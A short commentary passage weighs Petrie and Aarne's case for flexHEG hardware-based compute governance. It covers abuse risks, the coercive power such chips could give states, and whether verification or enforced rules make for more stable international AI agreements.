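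Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be badly abused. They argue that governments will adopt one only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and would then impose some oversight anyway, probably with less privacy. This is a reasonable argument for choosing flexHEGs over cruder controls, but a weaker one for choosing them over no controls.

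Aarne and Petrie also argue that chips used only for verification would give states no coercive power they don't already have. This seems too strong. A government can already order a cloud company not to host a banned model, but it may have trouble checking whether the company complies. With flexHEGs, it could demand a certificate every month and close any company that failed to produce one. They concede that the technology could make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

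Still, they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable and less open to abuse than one based on enforced rules. Under verification, countries that catch another cheating can abandon the limits at once. With enforced rules, a country that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign any update, leaving the others bound by the old limits. The main advantage of enforcement is that it can stop people whom the threat of retaliation doesn't deter, such as terrorists.
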